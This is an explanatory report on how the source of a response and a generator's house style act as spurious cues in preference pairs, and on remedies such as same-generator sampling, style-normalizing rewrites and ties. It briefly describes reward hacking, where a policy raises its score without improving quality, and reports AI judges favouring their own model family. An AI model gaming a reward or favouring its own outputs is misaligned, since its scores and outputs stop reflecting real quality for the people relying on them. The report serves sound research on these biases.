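# Same-generator pairs and style-normalizing rewrites for removing source cues from preference data

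## Preference pairs, reward models and the source of a response

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it to give responses that people prefer. Much of this later training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. A reward model is trained on such pairs to give any response a score that stands in for human judgment.

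The responses in preference pairs usually come from language models, and the model that produced a response is called its generator. When the two responses in a pair come from different generators, a reward model can fit the labels partly by recognizing the generator, and its score then measures authorship as well as quality. Researchers have tried several remedies, such as drawing both responses from one generator or rewriting both into one style, but each also removes something useful from the data.

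### How a pair comes about

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt and at least two responses. A labeler, who may be a person or another language model, reads the responses side by side and picks one. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes the usual scales, which have either five points with a tie in the middle or an even number of points and no tie. Training typically uses only which response the labeler preferred. That response may still be bad, because the labeler only judged it better than the alternative, and both can be wrong.

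Some pipelines label preference pairs without comparing the two responses. In mathematics, a program can check each answer against a key. A developer can also decide in advance that one generator is stronger and always mark its response as preferred, which gives a source-fixed label. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, in which GPT-4 supplied the preferred responses and the much smaller LLaMA-13B supplied the rejected ones.

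Datasets also differ in the source of their responses. A language model samples its words with some randomness, so it can answer the same prompt in several ways. Two such answers form a same-generator pair. The responses in the HH-RLHF dataset came mainly from a single 52-billion-parameter model. A mixed-generator pair contains responses from two different sources. UltraFeedback samples four models per prompt from a pool of 17. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two answers, drew on 20 models in the version that Wang and colleagues describe.

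### From labels to a reward model, and from there to a policy

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write x for the prompt, y+ for the preferred response, y− for the rejected one and r for the score. Then

P(y+ preferred) = σ(r(x,y+) − r(x,y−)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(r(x,y+) − r(x,y−)) over all pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

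The training loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so a feature that adds the same amount to both cancels out. If a feature differs between the responses, the reward model can learn to predict the label from it, whether or not it is related to quality.

The trained reward model then serves as the target for a policy, the model being trained to produce preferred responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximize

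average r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, normally the policy before this stage, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, so if headings score well, it will write headings. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but quality doesn't.

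Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Estimating Z(x) is expensive, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of the other. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

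−log σ( β log(π(y+|x)/π_ref(y+|x)) − β log(π(y−|x)/π_ref(y−|x)) ).

Each training step makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The step is large when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly and shrinks as the ranking improves. If some surface feature is enough to rank most pairs correctly, then once the policy has learned that feature, the steps are small and do little to teach it anything subtler.

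DPO is still widely used, which Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) attribute in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* to its low cost and its usefulness where no program can check the answer. Rewards built from written grading criteria, or rubrics, are the newer alternative. Since DPO contains an implicit reward model, it can learn a misleading cue from the pairs just as an explicit reward model can.

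### One pair, several differences

Suppose a user asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. Model A answers only "3 hours 25 minutes", which is correct. Model B answers 4 hours 25 minutes, in a response with a heading, three bullet points, a line in bold and an offer of further help. Besides correctness, the two responses differ in length, layout, tone and which model wrote them.

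Model B's bullets and cheerful offer are part of its house style, which is the recurring wording, layout, length and tone of one generator or model family. A provenance cue is any feature that reveals the generator and can predict the label but has no bearing on quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) similarly distinguishes causal attributes, such as factual accuracy, which determine quality, from spurious ones, such as formatting, which only correlate with preference in a particular dataset.

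If generator A's response is correct, short and plain, and generator B's is wrong, long and formatted, a label favoring A's response is equally consistent with a preference for correctness, brevity, plain text or generator A itself. One pair can't distinguish these explanations. Thousands of pairs can if the differences occur separately often enough, but they may rarely do so when the same two generators produce every pair.

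Curci and colleagues turn this into a condition on the whole dataset. Take a spurious feature f that a response either has (1) or lacks (0), and define

Acc_f = P(f(y+) > f(y−)) + ½ P(f(y+) = f(y−)).

Acc_f is the accuracy of guessing the label from feature f alone, with a coin flip when f doesn't separate the responses. The condition is that Acc_f should equal ½ for every spurious feature. For example, headings can be common in the training data as long as having one doesn't help predict which response won.

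### Labeler bias and shortcut learning

The source of a response does harm by two routes, and they call for different cures.

One route is labeler bias. The labeler of the train pair may mark the wrong answer as better because it likes B's bullets or simply favors B. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two human readers chose the version with markdown formatting 57% of the time, and four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the readers did. The human baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 30 pairs and two readers, but noise is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. People have such tastes too. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public chatbot comparison site, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-rich answers may win votes over equally informative ones.

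AI judges also favor responses from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight model families compare responses from all four. How much more a judge supported its own family than the others had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of that family's responses, so the judge from the strongest family looked the most biased. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' support for the same family's responses. Every family got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other judges. Familiarity may partly explain this, since each word of same-family text was on average about twice as predictable to a judge.

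The other route, shortcut learning, can occur even when every label is correct. Suppose A answers 80% of such questions correctly and B 50%, independently of each other. A alone is then right on 40% of prompts, and B alone on 10%, so A wins 80% of the pairs with a clear winner. A reward model that has learned to prefer plain responses to formatted ones will pick the winner in those 80% without doing any arithmetic. It fails when A gives a short wrong answer and B gives a long correct one.

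Ordinary testing can miss this because held-out pairs from the same two generators contain the same pattern. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reported the general symptom on three benchmark tasks, where learned rewards had high test accuracy but led to poor behavior once a policy optimized them.

Real datasets are lopsided in the same way as the invented one. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, paired responses from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and used a reward model to pick the preferred one in each pair. About 70% of the preferred responses came from Gemma. When they instead labeled the Gemma response as preferred in every pair and trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on the pairs with DPO, the model began using emojis, bold text and bullets, and its raw win rate on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark fell from 10.4% to 9.0%.

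*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited EmoPrefer, in which people choose between two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in a video clip. A simple word-based classifier was 99.5% accurate at identifying which of seven generators had written a description. Always choosing the description from the generator with the better overall record matched the human choice on 66% of pairs. This result does not show whether annotators liked certain styles or certain generators described the clips better. Trained reward models do pick up patterns linked to the generator. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that generator identity was the strongest influence on what its reward models memorized in the PRISM dataset of human preferences.

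### What each remedy does to the pair

| Remedy | The train pair afterwards | Effect on labeler bias | Effect on shortcut learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-generator sampling | A answers twice: "3 hours 25 minutes." and "4 hours 25 minutes." | Stops favor toward one model. A taste for length or layout can still act on differences between A's samples | Generator identity can't predict the label. Other surface features still can |
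| Constructed worse response | A answers correctly, then writes a version with a deliberate slip | No labeler has to choose, since the construction fixes the label | Removes the difference between generators. Traces of the construction may replace it |
| Length matching | A short answer from B takes the place of the long one, or the pair drops out | Removes the pull of length only | Removes the length cue only |
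| Style-normalizing rewrite | Another model produces "The journey takes 3 hours 25 minutes." and "The journey takes 4 hours 25 minutes." | Reduces it if the rewrite comes before labeling | Reduces it as far as the rewrite removes the cues |
| Blinding | The texts stay as they were, and the labeler doesn't learn which model wrote which | Removes the effect of names only | None |

A simple way to construct a worse response is to leave an instruction out of the prompt. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g. The model writes one poem from the full prompt and another from the prompt without the instruction about the letter g, and the second poem becomes the rejected response.

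Two responses from the same generator can still differ in more than quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practicing lawyers to compare them. The better documents were also longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse document to be longer than the better one. They estimate that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. This association may not reflect bias, since careful legal work covers more cases and takes more room.

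Length matching has the opposite limitation, because it leaves every other source cue in place. In the EmoPrefer audit, only 310 of 1,625 pairs had descriptions within 15% of each other in length. On those pairs, a predictor given only the generators' identities scored 63.6, compared with 65.5 on the full set.

A style-normalizing rewrite goes further, but it can introduce rewriting artifacts, which are changes of content or new surface cues. For example, a capable rewriter may correct the wrong answer of 4 hours 25 minutes. If the pair was labeled before the rewrite, it now has two correct answers and a label that prefers one of them. Rewriting after labeling also can't undo a labeler's choice that was swayed by B's formatting.

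Blinding withholds from the labeler which model wrote each response. Attribution does affect ratings on its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten language models rated sets of story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list, so that no model's prose style could show. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its rating by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had chosen it. Without attribution, judges showed no general preference for their own sets, once the analysis controlled for quality and severity and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores. By contrast, the judges in Awuni and colleagues' panel saw prose without names and still favored related models. Blinding doesn't remove a model's style from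 its responses, and it doesn't change the reward model's training text, which never included the name.

### Same generator, on-policy and same family

Three relations that studies often vary together are worth distinguishing. If A writes both answers about the train, they form a same-generator pair, whichever model later learns from them. If A is also the policy in training, the pair is on-policy. If A writes one answer and a smaller model from the same developer's series writes the other, the pair is only same-family, and the two models can still have different habits. Curci and colleagues use same-family pairs, with Qwen3-4B's answer always preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's in their first experiments.

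In this report, "on-policy" preference data means pairs from the policy itself, but Lambert notes that the term often means data from the current family of models. The original DPO recipe is on-policy at the start because it samples both responses from the reference model, although Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public datasets. "Family" can be vague as well. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use it only for models with a common architecture and overlapping pre-training data. They treat inheritance, where one model is a fine-tuned version of another or has trained on its outputs, as a separate relationship. They found that AI judges tend to favor models trained on a related generator's text, so one family's style can spread to another through training data.

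These distinctions affect how one reads an experiment. Wang and colleagues compare pairs written entirely by the model being trained with pairs that set GPT-4o's response against the model's own. This changes both the number of generators and the share of on-policy text, and in one version the labeling method too. Huang and Goyal separate these factors better by training the same policy on pairs written entirely by the policy itself, entirely by Gemma or entirely by Mistral.

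### What the source is worth

A response's source can carry real information about its quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports training 8-billion-parameter models on pairs that always preferred a 3-billion-parameter model's response to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The trained models matched Tülu 3, an open model built from the same base with much stronger supervision, across 11 benchmarks. Curci and colleagues got far weaker results from the same recipe with other models, but the original finding would make little sense if the source carried no information about quality. According to *CHARM* (2025), reward models' average scores for different generators broadly follow the public's ranking on Chatbot Arena but are too high for certain generators.

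So a remedy that removes the source can also remove real signal. The most direct loss is in quality contrast, the difference in real quality between the two responses in a pair. In the train example, pairs of one A answer and one B answer have exactly one correct response half the time. If A writes both, that share is at most 32%, and it is lower still if A's mistakes cluster on the hard questions, as they probably would. The data may also lose coverage, the range of response quality and kind in the pairs. A reward model trained only on A's answers has no examples of answers A couldn't have written, including any better than A's best.

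## What theory says each kind of pair can teach

A reward model with only two terms is enough to show how the sources in a pair affect what training can teach. Let q be the quality of a response, and let s be 1 if generator A wrote it and 0 if generator B did. The score is

r = a·q + b·s,

and training sets the weights a and b. Each pair enters the Bradley-Terry loss as a·Δq + b·Δs, where Δ means the preferred response's value minus the rejected one's. A reward model that judged quality alone would have b = 0.

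### Why mixed pairs give the source a weight

Suppose A's response wins 80 of 100 mixed-generator pairs and, for now, that the reward model can't detect quality. Always picking A's response gives 80% accuracy. The slope of the average loss with respect to b is σ(b) − 0.8. At b = 0 the slope is −0.3, so b rises from the first training step and settles where σ(b) = 0.8, at b = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Now suppose the reward model can measure quality. If it does so exactly, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with quality as the score, the best b is zero even though A still wins 80 pairs, because A's better quality explains those wins. Real reward models measure quality with error, so the source is useful evidence. Suppose the quality of each generator's responses is normally distributed around that generator's average, and the measurement error is as large as this spread. The best estimate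 of a response's quality is then halfway between the measured value and its generator's average, so a response from A gets half of A's average lead over B for its source alone. This improves accuracy on new pairs from A and B, but it overrates a policy that learns to write like A without being as good.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive a general version for DPO. They treat the implicit reward as a weighted sum of features and assume that score differences stay small, which makes the equations linear. For the two-term model (with DPO's β set to 1) their solution reads

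E[Δq²]·a + E[ΔqΔs]·b = 2E[Δq]
E[ΔqΔs]·a + E[Δs²]·b = 2E[Δs],

where E is an average over training pairs. The source can gain weight by two routes. One is mean bias, E[Δs] ≠ 0, when one generator wins more often. The other is leakage, E[ΔqΔs] ≠ 0, when source and quality differences go together. Either one generally makes b nonzero, although the two can cancel, as they do when the reward model measures quality exactly. Only averages over the training distribution appear in the equations, so more pairs of the same kind pin down the same b more precisely and don't reduce it.

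Source-fixed labels are the extreme case. A wins 100 pairs out of 100, and no finite b is large enough to minimize the loss. With real text the answer is more informative. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if one generator supplies every preferred response and another independently supplies every rejected one, the fitted reward is

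r(x,y) = log( p_A(y|x) / p_B(y|x) ),

up to a constant for each prompt. This is the standard statistic for deciding which of two sources produced a text. Return to the train journey from 9:40 to 13:05, and suppose 80% of A's answers are plain and correct and 20% plain and wrong. B mostly uses headings and bullets, and gives a plain correct answer 10% of the time and a plain wrong one 2% of the time. The plain correct answer scores ln(0.80/0.10) ≈ 2.08 and the plain wrong answer ln(0.20/0.02) ≈ 2.30. The wrong answer wins because it is stronger evidence that A wrote it.

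### Same-generator pairs leave the source weight where it was

If the same generator wrote both responses, Δs is zero and the source term drops out of the loss, so the slope with respect to b is also zero. Training on these pairs can't teach the reward model to use the cue or to ignore it. A model that starts with b = 0.5 still has b = 0.5 after a million same-generator pairs, unless a separate penalty such as weight decay shrinks it.

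The starting point matters because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, which already have leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data and tracked their leanings using one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models initially leaned toward words about agency, and Gemma-based ones toward words about communion (warmth and connection). More preference data weakened these leanings, but the base model could still have a substantial effect even after very large amounts. The study concerns values, not provenance cues, but if leanings can survive that much training, one that the pairs never test should be even less likely to fade.

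DPO's implicit reward compares the policy with the reference model. The two are usually identical at the first step, so b starts at exactly zero, and same-generator pairs keep it there. The policy still keeps any stylistic habits the reference model had.

Real networks score responses using features such as headings, length and phrasing, rather than a separate weight for the source, and these features all vary within one generator's output. Suppose A uses bullets in 30% of its responses and B in 90%. If labelers comparing A's responses with one another like bullets enough that the reward model learns to add 0.5 points for them, B's responses gain an average of 0.3 points relative to A's, even though no training pair contained a response from B. Networks also use the same weights to process many features, so an update based on A's short answers can change the score of B's phrasing, and the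 pairs don't control the direction of that change.

### Balanced pairs and ties push the weight toward zero

Pairs move b toward zero when their two responses come from different sources and the source doesn't help predict the label. If A wins 50 of 100 mixed pairs and the reward model can't detect quality, the slope becomes σ(b) − ½, so training moves b toward zero from either side. For a binary feature, this balance matches Curci and colleagues' condition that Acc_f should equal ½.

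Once quality is included, leakage alone can produce a source weight, even when A and B win equally often and there is no mean bias. Suppose A wins half the pairs by two units of quality and B wins the other half by one. The two equations above then give a ≈ 1.33 and b ≈ −0.67, where the negative b is a penalty for A. With this penalty, the winner's score lead is 2 in both kinds of pair.

A tie avoids both routes. It pairs two responses of equal quality that differ in spurious features, and a coin flip decides which one counts as preferred. Because Δq is zero, a tie has no direct effect on a, and the random label makes Δs average zero. If 100 such ties are added to the 100 pairs that A won 80 to 20, again for a reward model that can't detect quality, A wins about 130 of 200 and b falls from 1.39 to ln(65/35) ≈ 0.62. b stays above zero because the original pairs still push it up. Same-generator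 pairs don't, so in the toy model even a small share of ties among them would eventually bring b to zero. The published experiments instead add ties to pairs that carry the cue.

Moya and colleagues also bound the effect. If a fraction α of the training pairs are ordinary ones and the rest are ties, then in the simplest case

(spurious weight with ties) / (spurious weight without) ≤ αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)v),

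where λ and v are the average squared spurious differences in the ordinary pairs and in the ties. With 30% ties and λ = v, at most 70% of the weight remains. If the squared differences in the ties are five times as large, at most 32% does. Ties with strong contrasts in style therefore do more per pair.

For their main language-model test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 pairs of invented hotels to choose the better of the two. True quality depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Seven irrelevant details, including the building's age and the lobby's size, correlated almost perfectly with quality in training. Ordinary DPO reached 92% accuracy on similar pairs but 64% when the researchers reversed the correlation. When ties made up 30% of the training set, accuracy stayed at 92% on similar pairs and rose to 87% on reversed ones. Accuracy on reversed pairs was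 only 77% when the irrelevant details in the ties still correlated with quality. In a separate sweep, the first 10% of ties produced about half of the total gain.

In a smaller experiment with synthetic features and a simple neural network, accuracy under reversal stayed near 25% as the training set grew to 128,000 pairs, but replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised it to about 70%.

These are favorable conditions, because the researchers knew which features were spurious and could set them at will. A follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asks which ties are worth including. The gradient of one tie, averaged over both possible labels, is

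(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d,

where d is the difference in spurious features and m is the score difference the model currently assigns to the tie. If the model is already indifferent, m is zero and the tie teaches nothing. Some ties even increase reliance on spurious features overall, because the remaining weights readjust. Picking the ties with the largest |m| requires only scoring them. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on reversed hotel pairs was 92.1%, against 74.6% with 500 random ones.

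The follow-up's second task is closer to a house style. The researchers took pairs of a safe and an unsafe response, always preferred the safe one, and usually gave it more emojis. They built ties by pairing a safe response with a copy of itself stripped of emojis. Selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy under reversal and random ones 59.3%, so much error remained even for a single known cue. Each tie is made by a simple one-sided rewrite, which suggests that developers could also use style-normalizing rewrites to make ties, by pairing an original with its restyled copy and labeling the pair at random. This works only if the rewriter leaves quality unchanged, since otherwise the random labels also teach the model to ignore real differences in quality.

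Naturally occurring cues look harder to remove. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1%, and traced such biases to skews in the training data. Fine-tuning reward models on counterfactual examples reduced their average miscalibration by 6.9%, a modest gain compared with the hotel results.

### Connectivity and margin

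Balanced pairs and ties both compare responses across groups. Without such comparisons, the data can't determine the groups' relative scores. For example, suppose generators A and B each write two responses, and each response is compared only with the other one from the same generator. Adding ten points to both of B's scores wouldn't change the prediction for any training pair, but it could put both B responses above both A responses.

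Pukdee and colleagues measure this weakness with a quantity they call connectivity. Take any two scoring functions f and g that the reward model could represent, and compute

E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_test(f − g).

Connectivity is the smallest value that a ratio comparing two functions can take. The numerator is how much the two functions disagree about the training pairs, and the denominator is how much their difference varies across the responses to one prompt in the test distribution. Connectivity is zero if two functions can agree on every training pair and still rank test responses differently. For a plain list of responses with one score each, connectivity is proportional to an eigenvalue of the comparison graph, and that eigenvalue is zero whenever the graph splits into separate pieces.

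In the toy model, suppose half the test responses come from each generator, quality has the same distribution for both with a variance of one, and a fraction c of the training pairs are mixed. The ratio is then 2 for the quality direction and 4c for the source direction, and connectivity is the smaller of the two. Random pairing gives c = ½ and a connectivity of 2. Connectivity falls to 0.2 with 5% mixed pairs and to zero with none. Pukdee and colleagues prove an error bound that is inversely proportional to connectivity, so for the same number of pairs, the bound is ten times looser with 5% mixed pairs than with random pairing.

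The formula contains no labels, so a set of mixed pairs that A wins 80 to 20 for bad reasons has the same connectivity as a balanced set. Connectivity describes how precisely the data determine the relative scores of A and B, and the bound assumes that the labels lead to the correct value.

Accuracy also depends on the margin, the true difference in score between two responses. The bound has the form

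accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − constant · complexity / (k² · connectivity),

for whichever k gives the best result. Complexity stands for how flexible the reward model is relative to the amount of data. Wide margins help because a moderate error can't reverse the order of two responses that are far apart.

To test both parts, Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks on a synthetic problem with 16 responses and a known true score. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, especially when training data were scarce. They then varied how they drew the rejected responses. Uniform sampling gave a connectivity of 3.3, drawing almost only very bad responses gave 0.03, and drawing almost only very good ones gave 0.006. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Deliberately raising connectivity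 helped only when the margins were already wide enough.

They also trained linear reward models on top of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested all of them on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
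| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The pattern fits the theory, since the best result combines a wide margin with fairly high connectivity. But there are only four datasets, and they differ in subject matter as well as in the source of their responses. HH-RLHF, for example, comes mainly from one generator, but Pukdee and colleagues attribute its low connectivity to its focus on safety. The absolute connectivity values may also be unreliable. Connectivity should equal one when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's own training pairs reach only 0.0009, probably because the smallest eigenvalue is hard to estimate from a limited sample.

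All of this assumes that one score per response can describe people's preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that when it can't, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy produced the responses. That model's scores match each response's average win rate against the policy's output. Suppose labelers prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each with probability 2/3. Such a cycle can arise when people with different but consistent tastes vote. If the policy produces all three equally often, they get equal scores. If it produces response 3 half the time and the others a quarter each, response 2 scores highest because it beats the most common rival. So two reward models, one trained on A's pairs and one on B's, can rank the same responses differently even with unlimited data and no source cue.

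### How much quality contrast one generator can supply

Same-generator pairs tend to have narrower margins, whose expected size can be estimated from order statistics. If the quality of one generator's responses to a prompt is normally distributed, two random samples differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The expected gap between the best and the worst is 1.69 standard deviations for three samples, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten, so each extra sample adds less than the one before.

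If B has the same spread as A but an average 1.19 standard deviations lower, A's response is better 80% of the time. With perfect labels, these mixed pairs have an average contrast of 1.51 standard deviations, which is a third more than two samples from A provide but less than the best and worst of three samples from A.

Assuming perfect labels is optimistic, because a person or model has to pick out the best and worst samples. If the standard deviation of a scorer's error is n times that of response quality, the true gap between the responses it picks from one generator shrinks to 1/√(1 + n²) of its size under perfect labels. At n = 1, 71% of the gap remains, and the scorer picks the better of two samples only 75% of the time.

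| How the pair comes about | Contrast with perfect scoring | Contrast at n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from A | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Best and worst of three from A | 1.69 | 1.20 |
| Best and worst of five from A | 2.33 | 1.64 |
| One from A, one from B, scorer decides | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| One from A, one from B, always prefer A | 1.19 | 1.19 |

With the noisy scorer, three ways of making a pair perform almost equally well. Always preferring A needs no scorer, so scoring errors don't affect it, which helps explain the appeal of source-fixed labels despite the cue they create. Five samples from A still give a higher contrast, but at n = 2 the contrast drops to 1.04, below that of the source-fixed pair.

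Scoring errors are rarely pure noise. Suppose the scorer's only error at n = 1 is a bias toward longer responses, and length is unrelated to quality. The highest-scored of five responses will then be 1.64 standard deviations better than the lowest-scored one and also 1.64 standard deviations longer. Sampling more responses widens both gaps equally. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses can therefore add a strong length cue to the data even when they all come from one generator.

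Extra samples still help on questions with one right answer, where a normal distribution doesn't apply. In the train example, at most 32% of A's own pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer. With five samples from A, the chance of getting at least one of each rises to 67%, again assuming independent mistakes.

Widening the gap also reduces coverage. In the synthetic experiment, connectivity collapsed when nearly all rejected responses were very bad, and a dataset made only of best and worst responses likewise leaves out comparisons in the middle. Such a dataset also does not extend far above the generator's mean quality, since the best of five samples is on average only 1.16 standard deviations above it. Half of the extra contrast comes from worse rejected responses. Matching the average response of a generator three standard deviations better would take the best of roughly 500 samples,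 which is one reason to expect trouble when a reward model has to score responses stronger than any it trained on.

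## Audits of trained reward models for reliance on the generator

In the toy model, the weight b showed how much the score depended on the source. A real reward model has no such weight, so researchers must infer its reliance on the generator from its scores. Suppose a reward model gives A's responses one point more than B's on average. A may write better responses. The reward model may also have learned A's style from labels that favored A, or it may have favored that style from the start because its developers built it on a model related to A.

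Audits separate these explanations by holding something constant. If two reward models score the same responses differently, response quality can't be the reason. If a reward model ranks a pair correctly only after training on it, its general rules weren't enough to rank that pair. Changing only a response's style and measuring how its score changes is more conclusive than either comparison.

### Model identity in PRISM

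Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was absent from five. They defined a pair's memorization score as

P(correct ranking | pair in training data) − P(correct ranking | pair held out),

with each probability averaged over the relevant runs. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a score of 0.5. Since a score near zero can mean that the reward models always succeed or always fail, they also analyzed the two probabilities separately.

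The PRISM dataset suits this question because it contains both same-generator and cross-generator pairs. Its 1,396 participants from 38 countries chatted with language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. On the first turn, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered. The highest-rated model then wrote both answers on every later turn. At most about 19,000 of the 57,900 pairs are therefore same-generator. Verhoeven and colleagues describe the models' names as available only afterwards, which suggests that the raters were blinded. If they were, a preference for a model's name can't explain the results, although a preference for its style still can.

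For comparison, they used the English part of the Community Alignment dataset, which has 137,000 pairs. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all four answers on each turn, and the dataset's creators sampled the answers to cover varied positions.

A small neural network then predicted each pair's scores from differences between its two responses, including their generators, user ratings, length and tone. A method called SHAP divided each prediction among these inputs. The table gives the average size of the three largest contributions in PRISM.

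| Feature group | Pair in training data | Pair held out | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator identity | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gap between the user's ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Generator identity contributes the most in every column. The reward models favored particular generators, largely those that users also favored. They often misranked held-out pairs in which the less favored generator won, but did much better on such pairs from the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associate certain generators' style with user preference and memorize the exceptions.

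A reward model that judges quality well could produce this pattern, just as shortcut learning would. If A usually writes better responses and users sometimes pick the worse one by mistake, even a perfect judge of quality would mispredict those choices in held-out data and could fit them in training only by memorizing. The regression can't rule this out because none of its inputs compares the accuracy of the two responses. It includes users' factuality ratings, but these cover whole conversations and are therefore the same for both responses in a pair. Generator identity may partly reflect quality differences that the other inputs miss.

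The ranking of the feature groups also depends on the measure. Used alone, generator identity explains 27% of the variation in performance on training pairs but only 2% of the variation in memorization scores. The gap between the user's ratings explains 36% and 21%, respectively. This second measure also has problems, since under it length and complexity explain almost nothing, despite their large contribution in the full regression.

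The reward models performed worse on same-model pairs than on mixed pairs, especially on pairs in the training data. Using generator identity to fit the mixed pairs would produce this drop, but same-model pairs in PRISM also differ in other ways. They come only from later turns, follow a longer conversation and involve only models that won the first turn. Two samples from one model also tend to be similar, which makes them harder for any reward model to rank. The regression controls for the gap between the user's ratings, which partly accounts for this similarity. A cleaner test would compare same-model and mixed pairs from the same turn of the same conversations.

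Reward models can still memorize preference pairs when every response comes from one generator, as in Community Alignment. There, the gap between users' preferences contributed most to memorization, followed by features of the users. Much of the contribution from user features came from people with at most a secondary education, whom the dataset's creators had recruited almost entirely in a second wave. The reward models were not given this information, so they must have picked it up from prompts and choices. They also relied too much on length in held-out pairs from both Community Alignment and PRISM. In the PRISM pairs they had to memorize, the preferred response was often short, sometimes only one word.

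Memorization is probably higher than in normal practice, because the researchers deliberately trained for three passes over the data even though validation accuracy peaked after one. The extra passes lowered accuracy on PRISM from 65% to 63%. A smaller set of runs with a three-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that all these findings are associations and that a causal claim would require controlled edits inside the reward model.

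### Sensitivity to model style

Knowing who wrote a response isn't the only way to measure house style. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how typical a response is of a given language model, whoever wrote it. For model m, they added up the log probabilities that m assigns to the response's tokens (words or pieces of words) and divided by the response's length in bytes:

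s_m = (1/bytes) · Σ log P_m(token).

This is the negative of the cross-entropy per byte. Plain, predictable text scores high under every model, so they subtracted the median score under a panel of nine other models:

Δs_m = s_m − median of the panel's scores.

If a response scores −0.20 under Qwen2.5-7B and −0.25 at the panel's median, Δs is +0.05, and the text is unusually Qwen-like. Fein and colleagues computed Δs for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 responses that 24 generators wrote to real user prompts. They calculated the rank correlation between Δs and the scores of five public reward models. The table shows four of the ten models.

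| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
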